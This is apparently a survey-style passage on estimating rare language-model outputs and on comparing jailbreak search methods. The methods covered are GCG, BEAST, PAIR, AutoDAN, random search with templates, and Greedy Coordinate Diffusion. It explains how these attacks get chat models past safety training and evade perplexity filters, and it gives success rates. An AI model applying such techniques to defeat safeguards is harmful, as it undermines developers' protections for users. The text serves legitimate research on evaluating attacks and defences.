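ARC was more interested in methods that don't need to find a trigger. The simpler of its two methods runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, and fits a bell curve to these gaps. The tail of the curve gives an estimate of the chance that the target has the highest logit.

The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent. A thousand inputs give a million pairs, and QLD calculates the share that would produce the target. Some pairs may produce it even though none of the thousand real inputs did.

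### The comparison

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. They tested eight input distributions, all of which draw each token independently. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of random pieces of Python code that end in a colon, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. A fourth consists of random English words, such as "is invent School not found from cm".

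For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use compute equivalent to about 65,000 forward passes. With that much compute, plain sampling would have a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output at least once.

They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

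r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. (ARC's summary prints the ratio the other way up, which would reverse the asymmetry.) Squared error would be useless here, because a method could answer zero every time and be off by at most 0.00001.

Both samplers beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being less like linear functions and responding more to combinations of tokens, which only MHIS can take into account. This explanation fits how the two methods work, but the trend is based on three models, and the results varied a lot between input distributions.

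David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, points out in *Low Probability Estimation* that this was a negative result for ARC's approach, since the search-based baselines outperformed it.

### Scoring the zeros

The ranking also depends on how one treats failed searches. A sampler that finds no trigger gives an estimate of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with a × xᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. Every zero then becomes b, a sensible guess based on the true probabilities of other tokens.

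Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester has no true probabilities to fit the formula to. They re-ran the benchmark without correcting the estimates, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD never collapsed to zero like this, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets.

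The paper's own method searches in stages over possible values of the model's final internal state. If a tenth of random states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, six stages reach a probability of one in a million, though each stage only has to measure a one-in-ten event. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat it, because overestimating is then the safer mistake.

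So the samplers' lead in the original test was partly due to the scoring. But methods that work on internal states face a problem like the rounding problem that defeats free embeddings, because they may count states that no actual text produces. The ground-truth probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest outputs. A one-in-a-billion output came up only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

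### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the eight input distributions resembles what people type. Their tokens are independent, which made ITGIS possible and MHIS convenient, but in real text nearly every word depends on the ones before it. The targets are single tokens, which a developer could block, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens. ARC acknowledges both the unrealistic inputs and the single-token targets as limitations. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and the same inputs, so their results don't show whether these methods work on a model of ordinary size.

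The samplers would fail to find some triggers at any size. ARC's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of each hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. The two-word password in ContextBench is a milder case, since one word alone has no effect. Hilton hopes a method could instead detect inside the model that several neurons firing together would cause the bad output, without identifying the text that makes each of them fire. QLD is far from doing this because it examines only the last layer.

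Matolcsi's more basic objection concerns the input distribution. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. The probability that all three appear together is 8 × 10^-12 if they are independent, but 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times as high, if they always occur together. The true probability depends on how people write, which can't be determined by studying the model.

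Matolcsi sees more promise in using the estimate only as a number to lower in training, while an adversary looks for distributions that raise it. This approach also addresses a gap in the argument from probability. An attacker can paste in a GCG suffix that would never arise by chance, so the suffix's probability under ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger, which depends instead on how likely someone is to try it.

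### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Several projects in 2026 kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often random sampling from the model produces a rare reply. The distribution here is at least well defined, because it is the model's own. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) used importance sampling, with an altered, less safe version of the model as the proposal distribution q.

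*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Metropolis–Hastings with a different kind of move. Each step cuts the text at a random point and samples a new ending from the model. Because the ending comes from the model's own distribution, its probability cancels out of the acceptance rule, which then depends only on the change in the score. This is the Monte Carlo counterpart of BEAST, which also takes its candidates from the model's predictions. The same move could produce realistic prompts for Wu and Hilton's problem, where the main weakness is that tokens are drawn independently.

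Dorman and colleagues tried it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the walk measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model still gave them a high probability.

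Liu and colleagues extended this work to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their method generates many replies in parallel. At intervals, it copies the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the replies' weights to match. On a small story model, for an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as direct sampling, but a version guided only by the event's own score was less efficient.

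The results on the larger models are less impressive than they look. For one group of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the true rate of harmful replies was 2.6%, and the method estimated 2.2% with a spread of about 0.5 percentage points from 1,024 replies. It beat two rival methods, but counting the harmful replies among 1,024 ordinarily sampled replies would have given the same spread. An event with a 2.6% rate isn't rare enough to need a special method.

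## Five jailbreak attacks under one limit on improbable text

A perplexity cut-off is a reasonable way to compare search methods if the same one applies to all of them, though it is a poor measure of risk. The attacks on chat models described so far did not share a cut-off. The tests of BEAST and AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) used filters with different thresholds and applied them only after the search had finished.

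*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, ICML 2025) tests five jailbreak attacks under a single limit on improbable text. Jailbreak attacks try to make a chat model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The limit reduced the attacks' success surprisingly little, partly because of what it measures.

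### A limit built from pairs of tokens

The limit doesn't use a neural network. It uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting how often the two occur together. Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs in about a trillion tokens of text. If C(a) is the number of times token a occurs, C(ab) is the number of times b follows it, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

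p(b | a) = (C(ab) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

Adding one to each count gives a small probability to pairs that never occur in the corpus. Otherwise a single new pair would make the perplexity infinite.

Take a tiny corpus with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and these invented counts:

| Pair | Count of first token | Count of pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| some fresh | 9,000 | 99 | 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 |
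| fresh oranges | 1,000 | 39 | 40 / 2,000 = 0.02 |
| fresh of | 1,000 | 0 | 1 / 2,000 = 0.0005 |

"Some fresh oranges" contains two pairs, so its perplexity is the square root of 1 / (0.01 × 0.02), or about 71. The perplexity of "some fresh of" is about 447.

The real measure uses windows of eight tokens. Each window has seven adjacent pairs, so its perplexity is one divided by the seventh root of the product of their probabilities. A prompt breaks the limit if any of its windows does.

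Measuring perplexity over windows matters because an average over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long stretch of ordinary text. For example, a prompt with 180 ordinary tokens at 3.7 nats each and 20 strange ones at 11 nats each averages 4.4 nats per token, a perplexity of about 84, which looks normal. A window that covers only strange tokens has a perplexity of about 60,000.

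The threshold is 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary text passes. This is very high, since a model that had learned nothing and gave each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score every text at 32,000.

A hypothetical window of seven token pairs shows how much odd text the limit allows. Each ordinary pair has a probability of 0.01, and each pair that never occurs in the corpus has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ because its first token is common. If three of the seven pairs never occur in the corpus, the perplexity is about 37,300 and the window just passes. If four never occur, the perplexity is about 268,000 and the window fails. The limit is uniform but not strict, since it excludes dense gibberish but allows a good deal of odd text.

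Counting pairs has some advantages over measuring perplexity with a language model. The limit is the same whichever model is under attack, and looking up a count takes almost no compute. Anyone can also check which pair made a window fail and where in the corpus that pair occurs. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks relied on rare pairs. Some of these pairs never occurred in the corpus, and others came mostly from particular sources, such as Reddit or computer code.

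The limit is weak because a bigram model scores each token using only the one before it. Every neighbouring pair in "She bought some of the end of the day is a" is common English, but the text makes no sense. Of the three meanings of "plausible", the limit tests only a loose version of the first, that each token is likely in its context. It doesn't measure whether the whole text reads naturally or whether anyone would send it.

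### The set-up

Boreiko and colleagues tested the attacks with 300 HarmBench requests on ten open models. Each model had a safe system prompt, an opening instruction to avoid harmful answers. The same judge scored the replies for all five attacks.

The five attacks are GCG, BEAST, PAIR, AutoDAN (Liu et al.) and random search, which places a suffix found by search inside a long template written by a person.

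Each attack ran once without the limit and once re-optimised under it. This is a harder test for the limit than an ordinary filter test, because it measures how well a method can do when it searches for plausible text. A filter applied afterwards measures only how many of the method's usual texts happen to be plausible. The two measures can differ, as they do for GCG. Zhu and colleagues' filter stopped every GCG suffix, but GCG had not been searching for suffixes that would pass.

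The comparison also counts compute, in floating-point operations. Such a count is fairer than a time limit on one kind of graphics processor, and it avoids comparing steps that do very different amounts of work. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* gives the cost of one step on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Operations per step |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | 1.6 × 10^15 |
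| GCG | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| BEAST | 2.2 × 10^14 |
| PAIR | 9.7 × 10^13 |

GCG and BEAST have similar figures here, but a GCG run usually has 500 steps, while a 40-token BEAST run has 39 rounds. At these rates, the GCG run would take about 19 times as much compute. The figures for AutoDAN (Liu et al.) and PAIR depend on which helper model writes the prompts.

Boreiko and colleagues point out that the compute count for a new run omits the work that went into any ready-made template it uses. Someone had to find wording that works, perhaps after many attempts on many models. This omission makes random search and AutoDAN (Liu et al.) look more efficient than they are, because both start with such templates.

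### How random search works

Random search is probably the simplest method in this field. It needs no gradient and no list of likely tokens. To raise the activation of the imaginary citrus neuron, it would proceed like this:

1. Start with any text and measure the activation.
2. Choose a short run of neighbouring tokens at a random place and replace it with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
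3. Measure the activation again. Keep the change if the activation rose, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, changing shorter runs as the search goes on.

Replacing "milk today" in "She bought some fresh milk today" with two random tokens will usually do nothing or make the attack worse. If 50 of 50,000 tokens would help at a given position, one single-token change in 1,000 is an improvement. Ben-Tov and Sharif use a version of this random search that tests 128 altered copies per step, which at that rate would find an improvement about once every eight steps. It begins by replacing runs of four tokens, and it replaces the whole text after 50 steps without progress.

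The method for attacking chat models comes from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024). Its objective is the log-probability of a single word of agreement at the start of the reply. The search needs only this number from each query, so they could also run it on commercial models that returned log-probabilities at the time.

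Random search does not favour fluent text. Like GCG, it draws replacements from the whole vocabulary, and its suffixes are no more likely than GCG's to be language. If a limit on improbable text hurt any method badly, it would probably be random search or GCG.

### What the limit cost

The table gives the average share of requests on which each attack succeeded, over all ten models.

| Attack | Without the limit | With the limit | Share of successes lost |
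|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 | 8% |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 | 14% |
| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 14% |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0% |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |

The differences between attacks are much larger than the effect of the limit. Even with the limit, GCG succeeded more often than PAIR or BEAST did without it.

The limit did not reduce the success of PAIR or BEAST, at least to two decimal places. Most of their texts would have passed anyway, because a language model writes PAIR's prompts and BEAST draws each token from the target model's predictions given all the preceding text. That is a much stricter condition than being a reasonable neighbour of the previous token. Both attacks had little success even without the limit, so the limit did not cause their weakness.

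AutoDAN (Liu et al.) starts from human writing, yet it lost the same share of its successes as GCG did. Starting from fluent text evidently doesn't guarantee that a search will stay within even a lenient limit.

GCG's small drop in success is the most informative result, because GCG has neither a template nor any built-in preference for plausible text. With 300 requests on ten models, each average covers 3,000 attempts, so a drop of four points is unlikely to be chance. GCG still kept about six in seven of its successes. Its success fell far more in Zhu and colleagues' test, even with a fluency penalty. Their filter had a much lower threshold and used a neural network that processes the whole context, so the difference in results probably comes as much from the two limits as from the search.

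Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on discrete search do much better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. Random search and GCG did much better than PAIR, but BEAST, which is also a discrete search, came last. Searching over tokens seems to help only if the search can try enough of them.

### How much the template contributes

Random search had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.28, a gap more likely due to the template than to GCG's use of gradients. Random search wraps the request and suffix in a long set of written instructions, while GCG adds its suffix directly to the request.

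Andriushchenko and colleagues reported the template's effect separately, using GPT-4 as the judge. The last column is for searches starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search from a reused suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

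On these models the template does little by itself, and most of the gain comes from adding the search. But the table has no column for random search without a template, so it doesn't show whether the search would work alone. For Llama-2-7B, the paper cites an earlier figure of 54% for GCG, which uses no template. Random search with its template did no better than that until it also had a good starting suffix.

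For a fourth model, by contrast, the choice of template mattered far more than search. This model, R2D2, has 7 billion parameters and was specially trained against adversarial suffixes. The standard template succeeded on 8% of requests, and search starting from a reused suffix raised this only to 12%. A different written template succeeded on 90% without search, and random search raised that to 100%.

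Results on a newer model, Gemma-3-12B, most clearly separate the template's effect from that of the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif put a row of exclamation marks in place of the searched suffix. This dummy suffix scored 2% when placed directly after the request and 72% inside the template from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Replacing the exclamation marks with suffixes from MAC, a relative of GCG, raised the average by at most about 6 points. When they searched for one suffix for ten requests at once, two variants scored lower than the template with no search.

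They also compared the search methods without a template. RAL, the best method without a gradient, ranked slightly below GCG, so random search must have ranked below GCG too. That reverses the order of random search and GCG in Boreiko and colleagues' table.

The template also makes random search's seven-point drop, from 0.89 to 0.82, a poor measure of how much the plausibility limit weakens the search itself. Most of the template is ordinary written English, which a bigram limit is unlikely to reject. Banning searched text altogether would lower the success rate by only about six points on a model like Gemma-3-12B, where the template accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, but would reduce it to zero on Llama-2-7B. The average over ten models mixes such cases. Running GCG and BEAST inside the same template, under the same limit, would be a much better test.

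### Why BEAST scored so much lower than before

BEAST's average of 10% looks hard to reconcile with its first results. Sadasivan and colleagues reported one-minute success rates that average 66% over the four models that didn't already comply with nearly everything.

The two studies define success differently. The original test counted an attack as successful if at least one of five replies contained no refusal phrase. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of containing none, the success rate would be 41%. That rule alone could account for a large part of the gap.

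The refusal-phrase check can also overcount successes. It overcounted badly for GCG on Gemma-2-2B but hardly at all for BEAST on Vicuna-7B, so the judge could account for much of the difference for some models and very little for others.

The system prompt is the other likely cause. The example that Sadasivan and colleagues print for LLaMA-2 has no system prompt, while all ten models in the later comparison had one with an instruction to behave safely. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a safety prompt with the Llama models, because it makes them more resistant. A search that barely gets past a model's refusals may fail once such an instruction is added.

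The choice of models and requests must matter too. BEAST scored 9% to 12% on LLaMA-2-7B in the original test, close to its later average. A set with more models that refuse as firmly as LLaMA-2 would have lowered the average even with the old judge. No one changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. The limit on improbable text did not cause it, because BEAST's average was the same without the limit.

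Methods other than BEAST also look weaker under these conditions. Boreiko and colleagues found lower success rates on modern safety-trained models than earlier work had reported. GCG, for example, averaged 28% here, while Zou and colleagues had reported success rates at least twice as high.

### A stricter limit and its cost to ordinary users

When Boreiko and colleagues made the limit much stricter, lowering the threshold until only 95% of ordinary text passed, the attacks succeeded on at most about 25% of requests to Llama-2-7B. Requiring plausible text therefore reduces attack success even when plausibility means only likely pairs of tokens. The small drops in success in the main comparison depend on a threshold that allows very unlikely pairs.

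The stricter threshold would be hard to use in a deployed system because it rejects one ordinary text in 20, compared with one in 1,000 at the original setting. If applied to whole messages at ChatGPT's reported volume of 2.5 billion a day, the stricter threshold would wrongly reject 125 million messages a day, and the original would wrongly reject 2.5 million.

Nearly all the rejected messages would be ordinary ones. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 100 attacks, and the stricter limit rejects about 50,000 ordinary messages. Even if it caught every attack, only about one rejected message in 500 would be an attack.

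The errors also fall unevenly. Boreiko and colleagues tried the limit on requests in other languages, and it rejected 68.7% of those in Finnish, probably because the corpus contains very little Finnish. Many Finnish token pairs occur rarely or never in the corpus, so the bigram model can't distinguish them from gibberish.

So the limit blocks more than two-thirds of ordinary requests from Finnish speakers, while GCG keeps six-sevenths of its successes. The 99.9% pass rate for ordinary text holds only for text like that used to set the threshold. Adding Finnish text to the counts should help Finnish users, but it would also let attacks use more pairs, since the limit doesn't require a prompt to stay in one language.

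This matters little for a benchmark, because the requests are in English and every attack faces the same rule. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the benchmark's limit as a filter, though detectors that look beyond perplexity may suit that purpose better.

### The model's own perplexity as the limit

If the bigram limit is lenient because it considers only neighbouring tokens, a limit based on the target model's perplexity should be harder to satisfy. The model uses all the preceding text to predict each token, so perplexity should rise a few words into "She bought some of the end of the day is a".

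Boreiko and colleagues compared the two limits on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests. The attack's success rate was 0.62 under both limits, but it used more than four times as much compute when the limit was based on the model's own perplexity.

Equal success rates suggest that the bigram model's short context wasn't why the attack succeeded. This evidence is weak because a rate of 0.62 is 31 successes in 50, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. It also comes from only one model, and the other nine may assign probabilities to odd text quite differently.

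The extra compute may have arisen because scoring text with a neural network takes more computation than looking up pairs in a table. Or the search may have needed more attempts to find suitable text. In that case, the model's own perplexity is a somewhat better defence, because each successful attack takes more compute, even though attacks still succeed. For a benchmark, the bigram limit is the better choice either way, because it produced the same result with less than a quarter of the compute and doesn't change with the target.

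### The same methods on newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 methods on later models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran each method 45 times on every model, with three random starts for each of 15 requests. Each run could use up to 3 × 10^17 floating-point operations, counted by Boreiko and colleagues' method, which is roughly one full run of GCG.

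Ranking by loss on the target reply put GCG well ahead of BEAST. Ranking by how harmful a judge found the actual replies gave a very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

BEAST ranked higher when every method had less compute. It reaches a fairly low loss quickly, then stops improving. The original one-minute test therefore favored BEAST, while a comparison that lets GCG finish puts BEAST at a disadvantage. BEAST could still be a sensible choice for someone who needs quick results on many prompts.

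The methods also ranked in a similar order on a task unrelated to refusals. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the same 14 methods to add 30 tokens to a passage so that a search engine would rank it highly for chosen queries. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, and GCG came third, behind two of its own variants. Gradient search therefore seems good at finding effective tokens in general, not only at exploiting a quirk of chat models.

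These tests excluded special tokens and characters outside the basic English set but put no limit on perplexity, so they can't show whether requiring plausible text would reduce attack success more or less on newer models. There is some reason to expect a larger reduction on models that refuse more firmly. For example, the prompts from AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) were much less predictable on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on Vicuna-7B, and still succeeded less often.

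## Greedy Coordinate Diffusion and hard-to-translate text: keeping the meaning

Suppose someone wants a lemon tart recipe from a model trained to refuse recipes. A search finds a fluent prompt that the model answers, but the prompt asks about the history of lemon tart. Although the prompt would pass a perplexity limit and the model doesn't refuse it, the search has failed because the answer contains no recipe.

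Perplexity can't detect this failure because it scores the found text without comparing it to the original request. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) made the same point about attacks on translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" completely changes the translation, but it should, because the source now means something different. They therefore measure how much meaning the source and the translation each lose, and count an attack as successful only if the translation loses more.

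For chat models, the drop in answer quality is called the jailbreak tax. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse maths and biology questions, used attacks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. If a model normally gets 90% right and an attack lowers this to 45%, the tax is 50%. Methods that rewrite the request, such as PAIR, had the highest tax, up to 92% on maths. This may be because the question changed, but an attack can also distract the model. The tax shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6.

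### Filling a gap from both sides

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (GCD; Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) tries to produce text that is fluent, effective and faithful to the request. It tests token changes exactly, as GCG does, but takes its candidates from a diffusion language model, the kind of model that refills text in EPO-Inpainting. Using a model to fill gaps is an older idea. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) and *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) both used BERT to propose words for attacks on text classifiers.

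Take the sentence "She bought some fresh ___ from the fishmonger." A next-word model, the source of BEAST's candidates, ignores "from the fishmonger", while a gap-filling model uses it. Their probabilities are related by

p(word | both sides) ∝ p(word | left side) × p(right side | left side, word)

With invented numbers, two candidates might compare like this:

| Word | Probability as next word | Probability of the rest after it | Product |
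|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |
| salmon | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

"Milk" is six times as likely as "salmon" to be the next word, but "salmon" is 33 times as likely as "milk" to fill the gap when the rest of the sentence is taken into account. A next-word model could also calculate how likely each word is to fill the gap, but it would have to score the rest of the sentence again for every candidate, while a diffusion model needs only one pass. GCD uses Dream 7B, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained on text with between a few and nearly all of the tokens hidden.

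For the imaginary citrus neuron, gradient ranking might put "orange" first for this gap and many others, whether or not it fits. Gap filling has the opposite weakness, since it would produce "salmon" whatever the neuron responds to. GCD relies on the exact check to find the useful tokens among the plausible ones. It needs the target model's log-probabilities but not its gradients.

### Success, perplexity and faithfulness

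Turbal and colleagues used 48 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and gave each method up to an hour per request. A classifier from HarmBench labeled each reply as compliant or not. A second classifier, StrongREJECT, scored from 0 to 1 how fully the reply provided what an attacker would want. The table gives the success rate and then the average StrongREJECT score. TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once, and Inpainting samples prompts from a diffusion model.

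| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% (0.04) | 4% (0.12) | 52% (0.53) | 4% (0.05) |
| GCG | 0% (0.01) | 69% (0.49) | 77% (0.64) | 4% (0.04) |
| PAIR | 4% (0.14) | 25% (0.52) | 42% (0.50) | 21% (0.30) |
| TAP | 6% (0.06) | 33% (0.51) | 50% (0.49) | 17% (0.13) |
| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | 0% (0.16) | 92% (0.81) | 96% (0.81) | 0% (0.00) |
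| Inpainting | 23% (0.16) | 85% (0.43) | 90% (0.74) | 29% (0.26) |
| GCD | 85% (0.72) | 98% (0.78) | 100% (0.82) | 71% (0.66) |

GCD's advantage is very large on the two Llama models. On Qwen and Mistral it is barely ahead of AutoDAN (Liu et al.), which has a slightly higher StrongREJECT score on Qwen. With 48 requests, the difference between 98% and 92% is three requests. GCD's success rate on Llama-3-70B was 71% on this set but 83% on the full set of 98 requests, so the smaller set gives only a rough estimate.

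The comparison with GCG is not entirely fair. To save memory, Turbal and colleagues compressed the target models to four bits per weight, which seems to damage the gradient. GCG succeeded on 25% of requests with the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, but on none with the compressed version. GCD could also choose 80 tokens, four times the usual length of a GCG suffix, and it used other language models to pick the best of several finished prompts.

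GCD's prompts are fluent by the usual measure, perplexity, which averaged between 44 and 105 depending on the target model. The perplexity filter's thresholds, which 90% of ordinary user prompts pass, ranged from 245 to 536. The filter stopped every successful GCG prompt and none of GCD's. It also stopped none of the successful prompts from PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN (Liu et al.) or Inpainting, so GCD's advantage over those methods is its success rate.

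GCD's fluency depends on a fluency penalty in its objective as well as on the gap-filling candidates. Without the penalty, average perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 78 to 949, and the share of requests on which GCD both succeeded and passed the filter fell from 85% to 17%. As with BEAST, repeatedly picking the most effective of many likely tokens leads to unlikely text. Turbal and colleagues don't report how often GCD succeeded without the penalty when there was no filter, so it's unknown how much the penalty lowers the success rate.

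Faithfulness is harder to judge. GCG keeps the request word for word and adds a suffix, whereas GCD writes the whole prompt and could drift towards a milder request that the model is willing to answer. Turbal and colleagues argue that their target prevents this, because the model has to begin its reply by naming what the original request asked for. That opening doesn't guarantee a useful answer. On Llama-3-8B, GCD obtained the exact opening every time, but the HarmBench classifier counted only 85% of the replies as successes.

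Their only measure of faithfulness is the StrongREJECT score, which rates the reply, not the prompt. A low score could mean that the prompt asked for something milder, or that the model understood the request and answered it badly. The score still catches some failures that the success rate misses. On Qwen, Inpainting succeeded more than three times as often as PAIR but had a lower StrongREJECT score, so many of its "successes" probably contained little of the requested content.

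The lay summary of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* says that the method achieves both natural wording and effectiveness. The evidence supports this for the two Llama models, because no other method tested performed nearly as well and the replies also scored well. But the search minimised perplexity under the target model, and the filter used the same score. Thompson and Sklar found that a search can exploit such a score, so human ratings of the prompts are important. The study relies on perplexity and printed examples to show that the prompts are readable.

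### Making a sentence hard to translate

A harmless task shows what can happen when people do rate the text. Translation systems now do so well on standard tests that the tests barely distinguish between them. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, use gradient search to turn ordinary English sentences into harder ones. They call the method Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO). It minimises

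D(t) + 20 × G(t) + 50 × C(t)

D(t) is the translation quality that a model called Sentinel predicts from the English text alone, so a low value means the text is hard to translate. G(t) is the negative log-probability that a grammar classifier gives to the label "acceptable". C(t) keeps the texts in the search similar to one another. No term compares the text with the original sentence, so the search can change the meaning. This is fine for a translation test, because the translation only has to match the new sentence.

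The search keeps about 50 texts and uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens, much as GCG does. The two versions of ATO keep the text natural in different ways:

- ATO-Direct replaces only whole words with whole words, from a list of about 10,000, and returns the text with the lowest perplexity.
- ATO-TwoPhase first allows word fragments as well, which usually produces nonsense. It then takes the hardest text and spends 40 steps only on lowering its perplexity, without checking whether it stays hard.

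Kalikman and colleagues print this result from ATO-TwoPhase:

| | Text | Perplexity | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today. | 19.77 | 53% |
| After | That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today. | 70.11 | 71% |

Between the two phases, the text was "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase turned this into a proper sentence, but only "at" and "today" remain from the original. Its perplexity is 3.5 times the original's, or 1.3 nats more per token, still well within the range of ordinary text. It works as a new test sentence, but would score 0 as a rewording of the original on the 0-to-5 scale that Michel and colleagues propose for similarity of meaning.

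The nonsense in the middle is surprising because the objective weights grammar heavily. On Kalikman and colleagues' printed scale, ATO-TwoPhase lowers the predicted quality from 0.29 to 0.00 on average. A fall in the probability of "acceptable" from 99% to 97.5% would cancel that entire gain. Either the search found nonsense that the classifier rates as acceptable, or the nonsense remained because the first phase selects its final text by difficulty alone.

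### Normal perplexity, worse grammar

Kalikman and colleagues modified 200 texts and translated them into five languages with three systems. They scored the translations with xCOMET, an automatic measure on which 1 is perfect. People rated every version of 25 of the texts from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how likely the text would be to appear online. They also rated the translations from one system, NLLB. For comparison, the study used a paraphrasing model and asked Qwen 2.5 72B to swap two words in each text to make it harder to translate.

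| Text | Perplexity | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 62 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Word swaps by Qwen | 119 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 225 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 69 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase's texts have the same average perplexity as the originals, but their average grammar rating is 1.6 points lower. They are also rated lower on grammar than ATO-Direct's texts, whose perplexity is more than three times as high. The raters used the grammar scale quite differently from one another, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

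Kalikman and colleagues found that the texts were harder for every system they tried, including two more in an appendix. Average xCOMET scores fell by 0.13 for NLLB, the weakest system, and by 0.09 to 0.11 for the other four, among them Gemini 3 Flash. This makes sense because the search used only Sentinel and never targeted a particular system. Sentinel is a weak guide to any single text, however. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.18 between human scores and the predictions of a closely related version. That is higher than the 0.12 for text length and close to 0.22, the most that any predictor could reach from the source text alone.

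In a simple control, replacing two words with random common ones lowered xCOMET further than ATO-TwoPhase did, for all five systems and all five languages. Averaged over the three main systems, the score was about 0.75 with random swaps and 0.82 with ATO-TwoPhase. This weakens the case for the search, which is worthwhile only if its texts are more natural than random swaps. The human ratings didn't include the random swaps, so they don't test this.

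It's also unclear how much of the fall in xCOMET reflects bad translations. For NLLB, the average score was 0.77 both for Qwen's word swaps and for ATO-TwoPhase, but people rated the translations 3.9 and 3.4 respectively. Some of the source texts have no obviously right translation, and a human translator would probably ask what the writer meant. For example, ATO-Direct produced "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram".

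### Where the cost goes

In the translation study, the loss of plausibility showed up mostly in people's ratings of the grammar rather than in perplexity. ATO-Direct's narrower choice of candidates improved the grammar slightly but made the texts easier to translate.

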